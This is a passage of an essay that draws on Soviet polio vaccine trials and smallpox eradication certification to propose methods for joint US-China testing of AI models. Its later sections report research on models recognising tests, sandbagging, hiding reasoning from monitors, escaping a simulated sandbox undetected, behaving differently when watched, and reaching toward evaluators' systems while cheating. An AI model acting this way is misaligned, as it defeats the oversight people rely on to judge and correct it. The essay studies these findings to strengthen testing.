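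Elsewhere, cases fell to between a third and a fifth of their earlier level after the vaccinations of 1959. In 1960 the Soviet scientists also compared regions that had used the live vaccine with regions that had used Salk's. Polio rose as usual in the summer and autumn in the Salk regions but not in the live-vaccine regions. This was better evidence than a fall over time, because both sets of regions went through the same season. But nobody had assigned the vaccines to regions at random, and the Soviet version of Salk's vaccine may have been a weak vaccine to compare against. Chumakov's factory made it, and in early 1958 a ministry commission had found conditions there so poor that it recommended closing the production line.

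The safety claim is harder to accept. Лашкевич writes that none of the 13.5 million people developed polio from the vaccine in the month after taking it. Smirnova cites a modern WHO estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 such cases per million uses. Even the lower rate implies about 20 cases among 13.5 million people. Many of them were at little risk because earlier infections or Salk's vaccine had already made them immune. But if four in five were immune, the expected number would still be about four, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2 per cent. Plotkin also doubts that the Soviet trials did no harm.

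The Soviet doctors may have believed what they reported. In July 1958 George Dick, a virologist in Belfast, wrote to Sabin that he had talked with Smorodintsev about a child in the trials who had become paralysed after taking the vaccine. Smorodintsev believed that the child, who had entered the orphanage only five days before, might have brought in a wild virus. This was possible, and nobody in 1958 could identify a strain by its genetic sequence, as scientists can now. While wild polio was common, a doctor could always blame it for a case that the vaccine had caused. At the health ministry, however, Smorodintsev said that the vaccine was safe, and Smirnova suspects that officially recognising this case might have ended the trials. The two men who had accepted personal responsibility for any harm also led the teams that decided which cases the vaccine had caused.

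### How the American trial of 1954 differed

Salk's trial is usually described as having nearly two million children. The magazine Distillations puts the number who took part at about 1.3 million, and most of the difference consists of children whose families declined the injections. In some areas the organisers simply offered the vaccine to one school year and watched the years above and below it. In others they drew lots between the vaccine and a placebo. Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan, who directed the evaluation, published the results for these placebo areas:

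| Group | Children | Cases of paralytic polio | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 200,745 | 33 | 16.4 |
| Placebo | 201,229 | 115 | 57.1 |
| No injections | 338,778 | 121 | 35.7 |

A vaccine's efficacy is the share of cases that it prevents: one minus the rate among the vaccinated divided by the rate among comparable people without the vaccine. Here that is 1 − 16.4/57.1, or about 71 per cent. (This is lower than the 80 to 90 per cent that *Fool’s-gold science* gives. An estimate depends partly on which cases the analyst counts.)

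The bottom row shows why the trial needed a placebo group. If Francis had compared the vaccinated children with those who had no injections, he would have calculated an efficacy of 1 − 16.4/35.7, or only 54 per cent. The vaccine, the towns and the summer were the same, but poorer families declined more often, and their children were more likely to have had a mild infection in infancy that left them immune. Families who accept a vaccine may differ from those who refuse it in ways that affect the disease, and randomly assigning vaccine or placebo among those who accept removes this problem.

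The Soviet trials had no such comparison, as Lashkevich says plainly. They mostly compared cases after vaccination with cases before it. Suppose a vaccine has efficacy *e*, everyone receives it, and polio cases would have changed by a factor *s* without it. The ratio of cases after vaccination to cases before it is then (1 − *e*) × *s*. The comparison gives only this product, so a fall in cases could come from an effective vaccine or from a year in which polio would have declined anyway.

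Some years had much less polio than others. Bernard Greenberg, a biostatistician and critic of the Salk campaign, reported in the Chicago Tribune that the rate of paralytic polio in the United States rose by about 50 per cent in 1958 and a further 80 per cent in 1959. The 1959 rate was therefore 2.7 times the 1957 rate. If it had dropped back to the 1957 level in 1960, *s* would have been 1/2.7, or 0.37, and a useless vaccine given to every child in 1959 would have seemed to prevent 63 per cent of cases. At that value of *s*, the smallest fall that the Soviets reported, to a third, would mean an efficacy of only 10 per cent, and the largest, to a fifth, would mean 46 per cent.

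These are unfavourable assumptions. The Soviet Union had recorded between 17,000 and 22,000 cases every year from 1955 to 1958, so a sudden natural drop across the whole country was unlikely, and the fall in the Baltic republics was too steep for an ordinary quiet year. The Soviet trials were good evidence that the vaccine worked but poor evidence of how well, and someone who distrusted the people counting the cases had no control group to check them against.

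Soviet scientists knew how to run a trial with a control group. In 1961 Chumakov's institute tested a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, on 26,000 people. It compared them with 52,000 who received an older vaccine and 115,000 who received none, according to *Arbovirology and Cold War Collaborations*. A control group was easier to arrange for this disease because people catch it mostly from ticks and not from each other. The live polio vaccine would have spread from vaccinated children and protected some unvaccinated ones in the same town, so Chumakov would have had to assign whole districts by lot. He could have done so without depriving anyone, since most people had to wait anyway. In 1959 there was only enough vaccine for about a fifth of the people who received it in 1960.

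### The doubts

Some of the American distrust had little to do with evidence. For Vargha, the question was whether the Russians and their numbers could be trusted. Free mass vaccination also reminded some American health officials of "socialised medicine", which they opposed at home. Soviet newspapers made things worse. On 17 June 1959 *Izvestia* blamed the "wolf laws of capitalism" for the lack of a mass trial in the United States, and readers could easily conclude from the article that Smorodintsev had invented the vaccine. American papers reprinted it, which made it look as if Sabin had criticised his own country while in Moscow. He telegraphed both Soviet scientists to demand a correction, and Chumakov replied supportively on 21 June.

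The first international conference on live polio vaccines opened in Washington the next day. The WHO and its regional office for the Americas sponsored it, according to Pan American Health Organization's *Live poliovirus vaccines* (1959). Sabin told the conference that his vaccine had proved entirely safe in about 4.5 million people in several countries, N.Z. Press Association's *Oral Polio Vaccine* reported that week. Most of those people were Soviet, and many had taken the vaccine only a few months earlier.

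The technical doubts would have applied to a trial in Ohio too. At a standards conference in Israel, scientists from 27 countries could not agree that the live polio vaccine was as safe as Salk's, according to JTA's *Scientists from 27 Lands Discuss in Israel Polio Vaccine Problems*. They worried that the vaccine virus would grow more dangerous as it passed from person to person, as a strain of Hilary Koprowski's had done in Belfast. David Dane, who had worked on the Belfast trial, put this worry in Cold War language in 1959, when he wondered whether laboratory "brain washing" had really cured the viruses of "un-American neurotropic activities", meaning attacks on nerves.

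Soviet specialists had raised the same objection in 1958, so it was probably not merely anti-Soviet. Chumakov responded by vaccinating everyone in an area within a few days, according to *Immunisation under conditions of scarcity*, a study of vaccination in East Germany. The vaccine virus would then have few people left to infect and would soon die out. This was sensible medicine, but it limited what the trial could show. If doctors elsewhere vaccinated a few children at a time, the virus could pass through many unvaccinated people in turn, which it had little chance to do in the Soviet trials.

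### Horstmann's inspection

Dorothy Horstmann was an American polio specialist at Yale. Her colleague John Paul recommended her to the WHO, which sponsored the inspection, and to Chumakov, who hosted it and so knew whom to expect. She visited Poland, Czechoslovakia and several Soviet republics from 26 August to 17 October 1959.

*The Sabin live poliovirus vaccination trials in the USSR, 1959* (Horstmann, 1991) describes her assignment as a detailed review of how the Soviets had designed and carried out the vaccinations and whether their results were reliable. Horstmann could examine the system for finding and reporting cases, and she was there during the months when polio normally peaks, so a large outbreak would have been difficult to hide. But she could not create a control group afterward, and she had no way to tell whether the vaccine or a wild virus had caused a case of paralysis.

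Her conclusions took account of these limits. She found no reason to doubt the Soviet surveillance of polio cases and judged the vaccine safe. She would not say how well it worked, because many of the children had already had Salk's vaccine and too little time had passed. A reader in Washington could therefore accept her report without accepting everything the Soviets claimed.

Horstmann attributed the quality of the work to the Soviet health service, which she described as "organized almost on a military basis". Vargha points out the irony that Americans distrusted Soviet data because they came from a centralised, authoritarian state, while Horstmann vouched for the data for the same reason. Her argument is weaker than it sounds, because a health service that can order every hospital to report cases can also order them not to. The disputes inside the Soviet system are more reassuring. In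 1958 a state laboratory had found live virus in a batch of killed vaccine from Chumakov's institute and asked the ministry to stop using the batch. Chumakov eventually won, partly because repeated tests found nothing wrong, but the laboratory had checked his work and been willing to object.

If Horstmann did not know about the paralysed child in Leningrad, she judged the vaccine's safety on incomplete records. Dick had learned of the case by talking to Smorodintsev, which suggests that an inspector should talk to the scientists as well as read their files.

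### Trials in other countries

Other governments had begun their own trials by then. During a severe epidemic in Singapore in 1958, doctors gave one of Sabin's strains to almost 200,000 children whose families had volunteered. Sabin had agreed on condition that laboratory control would be adequate. In Czechoslovakia, health officials vaccinated 140,000 children aged two to six in four regions in 1958 and 1959. They used vaccine that a Prague institute had made from Sabin's strains, and some from Chumakov. In 1960 they extended the programme to 93 per cent of the country's children, and Czechoslovakia had no confirmed cases in the next two polio seasons.

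Hungary is a less convincing replication. Doctors there vaccinated one county in early November 1959, examined 127 stool samples and began a national campaign with Soviet vaccine on 14 December. Hungarian officials based the decision mainly on trials abroad, above all the Soviet ones. Domokos Boda, a paediatrician in the delegation that went to Moscow to investigate, later wrote that he and his colleagues had met Soviet virologists who opposed the vaccine. The delegation recommended it anyway and "kept quiet about the controversy" at home. Hungary had just had a bad epidemic despite using Salk's vaccine, and the government wanted a vaccine that worked.

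East German specialists had their own reservations but dropped them directly after Chumakov lectured in Berlin in February 1960, according to *Die Impfaktion gegen Poliomyelitis in der DDR im Jahr 1960* (Wanke and Bruns, 2022). The East Germans also cited the results from Hungary, which had relied on the Soviet trials. Counting countries would therefore have overstated the amount of independent evidence.

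The failures of other live vaccines may have been more informative. In Poland, more than seven million children took Koprowski's competing live vaccine between October 1959 and April 1960. Polio cases then increased. Polish officials linked the increase to one of the vaccine's three strains, and in 1961 the country went back to Salk's vaccine. Mass campaigns with a third live vaccine, developed by Herald Cox, had disappointing results in Nicaragua and Costa Rica. Simple case counts could evidently expose a bad live vaccine, and at least one communist government was prepared to act on them. Both facts make the good results with Sabin's strains easier to believe.

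### The conferences of 1960 and the American decision

In May 1960 Soviet scientists presented their results in Moscow to 73 foreign colleagues from 19 countries and claimed more than the evidence supported. Science News' *Science Past from the issue of June 18, 1960* (1960) quotes them as calling the vaccine "completely harmless" and denying any risk that it would revert to a dangerous form.

According to University of Cincinnati Libraries' *The Albert B. Sabin Digitization Project* (2011), Chumakov reported on the mass vaccinations at a second Washington conference that June, where attendees also discussed guidelines for further work. An American scientist there asked whether the Soviet field teams' data were reliable. A Soviet delegate answered that "we in the Soviet Union love our children" as much as Americans love theirs. This was no doubt true, and it may have shamed some of the audience,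 but it did not answer the question, because people who love their children can still miss cases.

At a polio congress in Copenhagen in July, Chumakov ate some of the vaccine sweets in front of 700 experts, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Oral Polio Vaccine*, a dispatch of 28 July. This was almost worthless as evidence, since one adult polio researcher was very unlikely to come to harm. The conferences did more good by letting critics question the people who had done the work and by bringing together results for the competing vaccines.

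The Americans also had their own evidence, because the Division of Biologics Standards, the federal office that regulated vaccines, had tested the Sabin, Koprowski and Cox strains in monkeys. On 24 August 1960 the US Surgeon General published his expert committee's conclusions (Burney, 1960, *Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*). The committee chose Sabin's strains because every other extensively studied candidate damaged the monkeys' nerves more than the committee's reference strain did. Plotkin, who worked under Koprowski, thinks Koprowski's type 1 strain was at least as good as Sabin's, but agrees that Sabin's set was the best overall.

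The committee used the Soviet trials but did not accept the Soviet description of them. It wrote of the "known potentiality of reversion to virulence" two months after Soviet scientists had denied that threat. It recommended Sabin's type 3 strain but had reservations, because the strain tended to change after passing through people and produced less immunity than it should. It also saw that Chumakov's design was limited because mass vaccination had left the virus little opportunity to pass from person to person. It therefore concluded that American doctors should use the vaccine on whole communities in a planned way.

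The US government then took until 1962 to license all three types, while Hungary had gone from a trial in one county to a national campaign in about six weeks. Hungary moved faster partly because it had recently had an epidemic, whereas the United States had large supplies of a vaccine that worked fairly well, and Americans vividly remembered the Cutter accident. Politics also played a part. Clarke's doctoral thesis (2022) describes how Sabin's invention came to be known as a Soviet vaccine and how this affected its adoption in Western countries. West Germany did not use it widely until 1962.

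### What an AI test can copy

An American and Chinese AI test could use an inspector in much the same way. Each government could propose several of its own specialists and the host could choose among them, so that neither could easily disown the report. The inspector should be present while the test is running and have weeks to examine it. It would also help if the inspector, like Horstmann, gave separate verdicts on how carefully the testers worked, what harm they found, and how well a safeguard performs, because each side is more likely to accept or reject all the findings together if there is only one overall verdict.

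Raw records are easier to inspect in AI testing than in medicine. Testers can log every instruction, answer and action, and an inspector can regrade a few hundred attempts chosen at random. Horstmann could not have re-examined a child who had recovered or died months earlier. But a complete log may contain attacks that the testers want to keep secret, and the inspector still needs a technical way to check that nobody has altered it. The two sides should agree beforehand on what counts as a failure and let someone other than the model's developer decide doubtful cases. Otherwise an engineer can explain away a bad result, as Smorodintsev did with the paralysed child.

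AI testers can create a control group by running the same model on the same task with and without a safeguard, as often as they like, whereas a vaccine trial has to compare different children. Testers would still face Chumakov's difficulty once a safeguard was in general use. If AI incidents fell after both countries adopted it, the safeguard might be working, or criminals might have moved on to something else. Companies often release a change to some users before others, and choosing those users at random would help show which explanation was right.

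A laboratory in a third country could repeat the whole test on an open-weight model within days, without waiting for an epidemic, but it would need the owner's permission to test a closed model. In either case, the laboratory should write its own scoring program so that the repeat does not depend on the original. If it borrows the first team's scoring program and AI judge, it is relying on that team's work, much as Hungary relied on Soviet results when it used Soviet vaccine.

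The separate national decisions are the easiest part to copy. Washington and Beijing could publish the same results and still disagree about whether a model is fit for release. This makes a joint test easier to defend at home, because neither government has to promise in advance to be bound by the results.

### Consent

The polio trials are a bad model for how to treat test subjects. Smorodintsev tested the vaccine on orphans, who could not refuse and had no parents to refuse for them. In 1957 the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences also asked for 500 to 1,000 people with intellectual disabilities as test subjects. Smorodintsev later argued against using them, on scientific grounds, and it is unclear whether anyone went ahead. American practice was not much better. Sabin tested his vaccine on prisoners in Ohio who received a fee and slightly shorter sentences, so it is doubtful how freely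 they volunteered. Koprowski had given his vaccine to mentally disabled children in a New York institution.

The mass campaigns put pressure on everyone else. In Hungary the vaccine was compulsory up to the age of two and officially voluntary for older children, but doctors gave it in schools, and Red Cross activists visited families who had not come for it every evening. Vaccination was voluntary under East German law, but public appeals in the city of Halle did not say so, and vaccination teams there used the registers of residents that each building had to keep. People in Halle could still refuse, and officials recorded 881 refusals among 78,085 children and young people.

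Defenders of these methods can point out that children suffered in the American placebo trial too. In the areas that used a placebo, the group given it had 82 more cases of paralytic polio than the vaccine group, which was almost the same size. Nobody knew this would happen, and the children's parents had agreed to the trial. But a doctor who already believed in the vaccine, as Chumakov did, could reasonably have thought it wrong to give children a placebo. This is a fair argument against using one, but it does not justify using orphans or failing to tell parents that they could refuse.

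A live vaccine raised a further problem because it spread to people who had not agreed to receive it. A WHO expert committee noted in 1960 that countries bordering those using the vaccine were already worried about the virus crossing their borders, and it recommended that neighbours coordinate their campaigns.

Most AI tests avoid questions of consent by using invented bank accounts and harmless passwords. Consent matters when a test involves real people, as in an uplift study or a safeguard that a company tests on some of its customers. An agent that reads one customer's email also handles messages from people who never agreed to the test, much as a child given a live vaccine can pass the vaccine virus to others who never agreed to receive it. The two governments should apply whichever country's consent rules are stricter, so that neither can move the riskier work to the country where people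 find it harder to refuse. They should also exclude soldiers, prisoners and the developers' own employees from such studies, and publish how many of the people they asked declined to take part.

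## Showing that a danger is absent

The polio trials set out to show that a vaccine worked, whereas health officials at the end of the smallpox campaign had to show that a disease no longer existed. Failing to find smallpox did not prove it was gone, since the searchers might have missed it. Anyone who tests an AI model for a dangerous behaviour and doesn't see it has the same problem.

If governments had wrongly believed that smallpox was gone, they would have stopped vaccinating, and a hidden outbreak would then have spread through a population that was less protected every year.

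### How the WHO certified that smallpox was gone

In April 1971 Brazil had what seemed to be the last case of smallpox in the Americas, and the WHO's smallpox unit had to decide what evidence would convince other countries that the disease was gone. According to *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the official history by Fenner and colleagues, the unit borrowed a principle from earlier campaigns against malaria and a disease-carrying mosquito. A visiting team sees too little of a country to show by itself that a disease is absent, so the national health service gathers the evidence and outsiders judge whether that service would have noticed a case.

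Smallpox suited this approach unusually well. It had no animal carrier, did not lie dormant, and did not spread from people without symptoms. A country with no visible cases therefore had no smallpox spreading. The same reasoning would fail for tuberculosis, which can stay hidden in the body for years.

To show that it was free of smallpox, a country had to keep looking for at least two years without finding a case. A WHO group had chosen this period in 1967 without much discussion, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers had found outbreaks up to 34 weeks after they thought the disease had stopped spreading. A longer wait could also make up for weaker surveillance, because smallpox survives only by infecting new people and would have caused hundreds of cases in that time if it were still spreading.

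During the wait, mobile teams visited schools, markets and clinics, showed people a picture of a smallpox patient and asked whether they had seen anyone like that. They usually aimed to cover at least 20 to 25 per cent of the population. In the last countries to have smallpox, searchers went house to house. Other staff then revisited a random selection of these places, up to a tenth each month, to check whether the searchers had done their work.

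In Ethiopia, searchers visited 20,322 of the country's 20,828 farmers' associations between November 1978 and April 1979 and reached about 20 million people, directly or through neighbours, according to *The Completion of Global Certification*, another chapter of the history. They investigated 7,260 cases of fever with a rash and found no smallpox. Teams also returned to the sites of the last outbreaks in 64 districts and discovered two outbreaks that the campaign had missed, both from before the country's last known case in August 1976. These discoveries showed that the searches could find old outbreaks, but also that the earlier reporting had been incomplete.

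Where the severe form of smallpox had been common, teams also looked for facial scars, which about 70 per cent of survivors kept. In a country that had recently had smallpox, some older children were bound to have scars, so a team that found none had probably not looked properly. The age of the youngest scarred child helped date the last outbreak. National teams ran these surveys in 39 countries and found no child who had fallen ill after the last reported case. The milder form in Ethiopia and Somalia rarely left scars, so officials there tracked chickenpox instead, reasoning that a health service able to find chickenpox would also find smallpox.

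The WHO's rewards for reporting a smallpox case began in Indonesia, where local officials had concealed cases because they feared punishment for failing to control the disease. In parts of India, health officers who reported a case risked a transfer. A reward showed that the government wanted reports, and junior staff who hoped for the money bypassed superiors who stayed silent. It also helped check the work of the searchers, who were supposed to tell people about it. The amount changed from time to time, so the figure a villager remembered showed how recently the news had arrived. In 1978 the WHO offered $1,000 for a confirmed case anywhere in the world, and nobody collected it.

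Health workers sent samples from suspicious cases to Geneva, which passed them to a laboratory in Atlanta or Moscow. The two laboratories tested 288 samples in 1974, 4,650 in 1978 and 4,280 in 1979. None was positive after October 1977. Each superpower thus relied on the other for part of the testing, although most samples would have gone to only one laboratory.

Then an international commission visited. Its members read the country's report and chose for themselves which villages and clinics to see, favouring places with poor records. They could declare themselves satisfied or list the further measures they required. Seventy-six experts from 48 countries served on these commissions.

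The first commission, in South America in 1973, did poor work. Brazil insisted that one of its own senior health officials chair it, and the members examined the records superficially. For Indonesia the next year, the WHO chose an American chairman and asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, because smallpox in Indonesia would threaten those countries first. Both nominees arrived very doubtful that smallpox was gone, and one thought there were almost certainly cases in the slums of Jakarta. The WHO welcomed their doubt because other countries would take more notice if skeptics changed their minds. An Indonesian health official invited the commission to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries". By the same reasoning, Chinese and American experts would be good judges of each other's AI models.

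The last person to catch smallpox naturally, Ali Maow Maalin, fell ill in Merca, Somalia, on 26 October 1977. Exactly two years later, visiting commissions certified his part of Africa free of the disease. By then a global commission of independent experts was overseeing certification. It required special measures in 79 countries. Visiting commissions certified 63 of them, and for the other 16 it relied on expert visits or detailed reports. Another 121 countries and territories, where the risk was low, signed a declaration that they had been free of smallpox for at least two years. The global commission approved its finding in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly accepted it unanimously on 8 May 1980.

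Most of this account comes from insiders. Fenner chaired the global commission, and Henderson and Arita each ran the WHO's smallpox unit. But they record their own failures, including the South American visit, and nobody has found natural smallpox since.

### Closed countries and war zones

China was the hardest case. It had no contact with the WHO until 1972. The next year it announced that vaccination had ended smallpox there by 1959, but it gave almost no details. The smallpox unit asked travellers to look for scarred faces in China and received about 15 reports, none of which involved a child. In 1975 the head of Nepal's smallpox programme examined 2,350 Tibetan refugees and found 43 with scars. None of the 43 was younger than 14, and none remembered catching the disease after 1961. Hong Kong declined to run a similar survey because it thought the matter politically sensitive.

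In 1977 China turned down a seat on the commission that was to inspect Bangladesh and Burma for smallpox. In April 1978 it refused to let a WHO team visit, saying its own thorough investigation had already settled the question of whether the disease remained in China. WHO officials then spent a year explaining, mostly in private, that they believed the Chinese but needed documents to convince everyone else. In November 1978 China sent two pages dating its last case to March 1960. The global commission said it was confident smallpox was gone from China, but still withheld certification. In April 1979 Gustav Nossal, an Australian scientist, asked informally what kind of visit China would accept, and found officials far less touchy than he had expected. A WHO team went in July, and the commission certified China on 9 December 1979.

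The Chinese account was incomplete. Neither an inspection nor a signed report had revealed outbreaks in the mid-1960s, after the official last case, and the WHO learned of them only in 1984. Practitioners of variolation, an old method of protecting people by infecting them with live smallpox, had caused the outbreaks. The certification was still right, because it depended on the absence of smallpox in recent years and the outbreaks were long over.

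Other countries were at war or politically isolated. The WHO could not easily send commissions to South Africa, Namibia and Southern Rhodesia, so it used individual experts. Democratic Kampuchea, Laos and Viet Nam had never had a WHO-sponsored smallpox programme, and long wars had weakened their health services, according to *Certification in Africa and Asia*. The WHO asked them for detailed reports. In Ethiopia, searchers entered some areas only when the fighting paused. When they could not enter, staff in neighbouring countries followed up rumours from across the border. In September 1977, while the Somali army occupied Ethiopia's Ogaden region, smallpox officials from both countries met in Nairobi and exchanged information about their searches.

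The WHO also used information that no government had sent it. In 1971 an American epidemiologist noticed smallpox patients in television news footage of a refugee camp in West Bengal. Neither the Indian government nor the WHO had known about the outbreak.

China's behaviour in 1978 shows why states should not read too much into a rival's refusal of AI inspections. A government that turns away inspectors may be hiding a dangerous model, or it may resent the suggestion that its word cannot be trusted. The WHO gave China time and a less insulting reason to agree, but issued the certificate only after the visit.

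### The arithmetic of finding nothing

Suppose a search has a 20 per cent chance of missing an existing outbreak. The probability that three independent searches all miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. In general, if each search has probability *s* of finding the outbreak, the probability that *k* independent searches all miss it is (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

The chance that all three searches would miss an existing outbreak, 0.008, is different from the chance that an outbreak exists. If officials had put the chance of a hidden outbreak at 10 per cent before they searched, three clean searches would reduce it to 0.1 × 0.008 / (0.1 × 0.008 + 0.9), or about 1 in 1,100. Someone who started with a higher estimate would end with a higher one, which is one reason rivals can disagree about the same clean result.

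The calculation also assumes that the searches fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that in one outbreak in ten, village leaders hide the patients from every team. If each search still finds 80 per cent of outbreaks overall, it must find eight-ninths of those that nobody hides. The probability that three searches all miss an outbreak is then 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 10 per cent. More searches of the same kind could not lower it below 10 per cent. A reward for reporting cases might, because a neighbour can report patients whom a village leader hides. A survey of scars might also lower it. The WHO used a mixture of methods, which protected it against failures that would have recurred if it had only repeated one.

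AI testers usually count attempts rather than searches. If the attempts are independent, they are subject to the same 3/*n* rule that limited what Sabin could learn from his volunteers. When 3,000 attempts to make a model do something harmful all fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts would succeed, but the test can't show that none would.

Suppose a billion people use the model, and one in 10,000 of them makes a harmful request of the tested kind each day, for a total of 100,000 requests a day. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 harmful answers a day, or 36,500 a year. To be confident that the average is below one harmful answer a day, the tester would need about 300,000 attempts with no failures. If the failure could occur in any ordinary conversation, and each user had one conversation a day, the tester would need three billion.

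An attacker can raise the odds of success by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The WHO's laboratory figures would be weak evidence by this standard alone. None of the 8,930 samples from 1978 and 1979 was positive, which puts the share of smallpox among such samples below about 1 in 3,000 and could still mean a few cases. But health workers had picked those samples because they suspected smallpox, and an undetected outbreak would have grown until somebody noticed it. A rare fault in an AI model doesn't need to spread, and can remain unnoticed for months until someone happens to make the request that triggers it.

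### Models that recognise a test

The smallpox virus could not detect a search for it, but OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers testers expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal a test.

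This undermines the rule of 3/*n*, because thousands of clean results may all have the same cause. Let *p* be a model's failure rate in ordinary use and *q* the share of tests that it recognises, and assume the worst, which is that it never fails a test it recognises. Its failure rate under test is then *p* × (1 − *q*). The 3,000 clean attempts put a limit of 1 in 1,000 on that product, and the limit on *p* itself is higher:

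| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate in ordinary use that 3,000 clean attempts can rule out |
|---|---|
| None | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | Above 1 in 500 |
| 90% | Above 1 in 100 |
| 99% | Above 1 in 10 |
| All | None |

A model that recognises a test does not always change its behaviour, so the situation is probably better than this. But testers can't work out *q* from the clean results, and repeating the same test won't help, just as more searches would not have found the hidden patients.

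Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, does the most damage to tests of ability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control* (2026), a January summary by the law firm CMS, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they tried to do so unprompted. In December 2025 AISI also published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. It used an "auditing game", in which one team prepares models that may be underperforming on purpose and another team tries to identify them. As in the survey of scars, somebody knows the right answer, so a detection method that misses it loses credibility. But people made these models sandbag, and a method that catches them might miss a model that had learned to do it in some other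 way.

Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, or have a second AI model monitor it, but this evidence is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on tests of models before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

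凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, covers several of the results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. An inspector who reads the log of such a model may see only the answer. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The study has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

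AISI also asked models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an enclosed computer environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it made. The figure was below 15 per cent for earlier models and 32 per cent for a model newer than Mythos, which AISI identifies only by a code name. These results are worrying, but the conditions favoured escape because Mythos was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards and researchers had told it to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

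Mythos refused to take part in 64 per cent of its runs, and AISI left these out of the calculation. That was right for measuring what the model can do, because a refusal is not evidence about ability, but a test of what the model tends to do should count a refusal as a good result. States running a joint test have to agree beforehand how to count refusals. If a model refuses 64 per cent of 3,000 attempts, only 1,080 remain as evidence about its ability, and the lowest failure rate the test can rule out rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 360.

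凤凰网 also reports that AISI found models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were being monitored. This is not necessarily sandbagging, but it shows one of the skills that sandbagging requires.

Concealment was also a problem in the search for smallpox, because people hid cases even though the virus could not hide itself. Indonesian officials knew that searchers were coming and had a reason to keep quiet. The WHO responded by changing the officials' incentives and by asking people who had nothing to lose by reporting cases. Testers can use these methods with a company's employees, some of whom may know about a fault that the company would prefer to hide, but nobody can yet be confident that the methods would work on a model.

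A bigger difference is that a country free of smallpox stayed free unless someone brought the virus back. An AI model can become more capable after a clean test without any change to its weights, because users connect it to new tools or find better instructions, as the early success of "think step by step" showed. An ability that nobody has yet drawn out is more like dormant tuberculosis than smallpox. People can also retrain a model whose weights they have downloaded. Even for other diseases, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history, warns that the campaign "cannot serve as a template". Testers should therefore record the model's exact version, the tools it had and the effort they made alongside any clean result, and the result should lapse when any of these changes.

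### Surveillance after the finding

A joint test that can't clear a model can still be useful if the states keep looking for danger afterwards, as the smallpox experts did after they announced their finding. The global commission attached 19 recommendations to its report. According to *Post-Eradication Operations*, the WHO kept a register of rumours and investigated 131 of them between 1980 and 1986. All were false alarms: 54 were chickenpox, 19 measles and 16 skin diseases, and 42 were mistakes in the news or in records. India investigated about 2,000 more on its own. The WHO also kept enough vaccine for some 300 million people and had inspectors check the laboratories that still held the virus.

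The surveillance found no smallpox, and its main benefit was making governments feel safe enough to stop vaccinating. The historians believe that without it, some rumours would have set off new mass vaccinations. Nobody can prove that, but some health officials did want to start vaccinating as soon as anyone reported a suspected case.

For AI models, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems* divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Two governments that had tested a model together could continue with five measures after its release:

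1. A register of suspected failures to which anyone can report, with a reward for the first confirmed report of a serious one. Employees of the developer should be eligible, and the company should promise not to punish them.
2. A preserved copy of each released version, so that investigators can repeat a reported failure on the same model. Laboratories in both countries should be able to do this, as Atlanta and Moscow could both test for smallpox.
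3. Regular checks on the monitors. AISI tested one of its own monitors, which looks for models that cheat on evaluations, against examples that people had already found. It treats the number of cases the monitor detects as a minimum.
4. A way to respond, as the vaccine reserve was for smallpox. The developer of a closed model can restrict it or withdraw it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it, so such a model needs more testing before release.
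5. A new test whenever the developer changes the model or gives it important new tools.

Ordinary security alarms belong in this system too. In one AISI evaluation of hacking ability, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model was so persistent in trying to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. This did no damage, but it triggered a security alert. The alert revealed behaviour that the evaluation was not meant to measure, much as a news film revealed smallpox in West Bengal.

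Continued monitoring raises problems that the smallpox register did not. Monitoring a popular model means reading private conversations, and neither government would let the other see its citizens' messages. The two could share only confirmed failures and the model versions involved. This would reveal much less, but each side would have to trust the other to report its findings honestly. Companies also replace their models too quickly for anything like a two-year wait, so much of the evidence will concern models that few people still use.

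Certifying that smallpox had been eradicated allowed countries to stop vaccinating against it. A joint AI test should not allow developers to drop their safeguards, because those safeguards help keep the failure rate low. The visiting commissions' second verdict is a better guide for the wording than a declaration that a model is safe. The testers could state that they would be satisfied with the model's release if the developer kept specified safeguards in place, reported failures to the register and submitted the next version for testing.

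## Guarding against secret programmes and copying

In 1980 the WHO declared that smallpox no longer infected anyone, but laboratories still held the virus. The Soviet Union had given the eradication campaign about 300 million doses of vaccine and, as Henderson wrote in *From Russia, without love* (2000), had been developing the virus for weapons at the same time. Officials in Washington or Beijing who want to stop a joint AI test can cite this, so the test's supporters should know how strong the evidence is and what it implies.

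### What is known about the weapons programme

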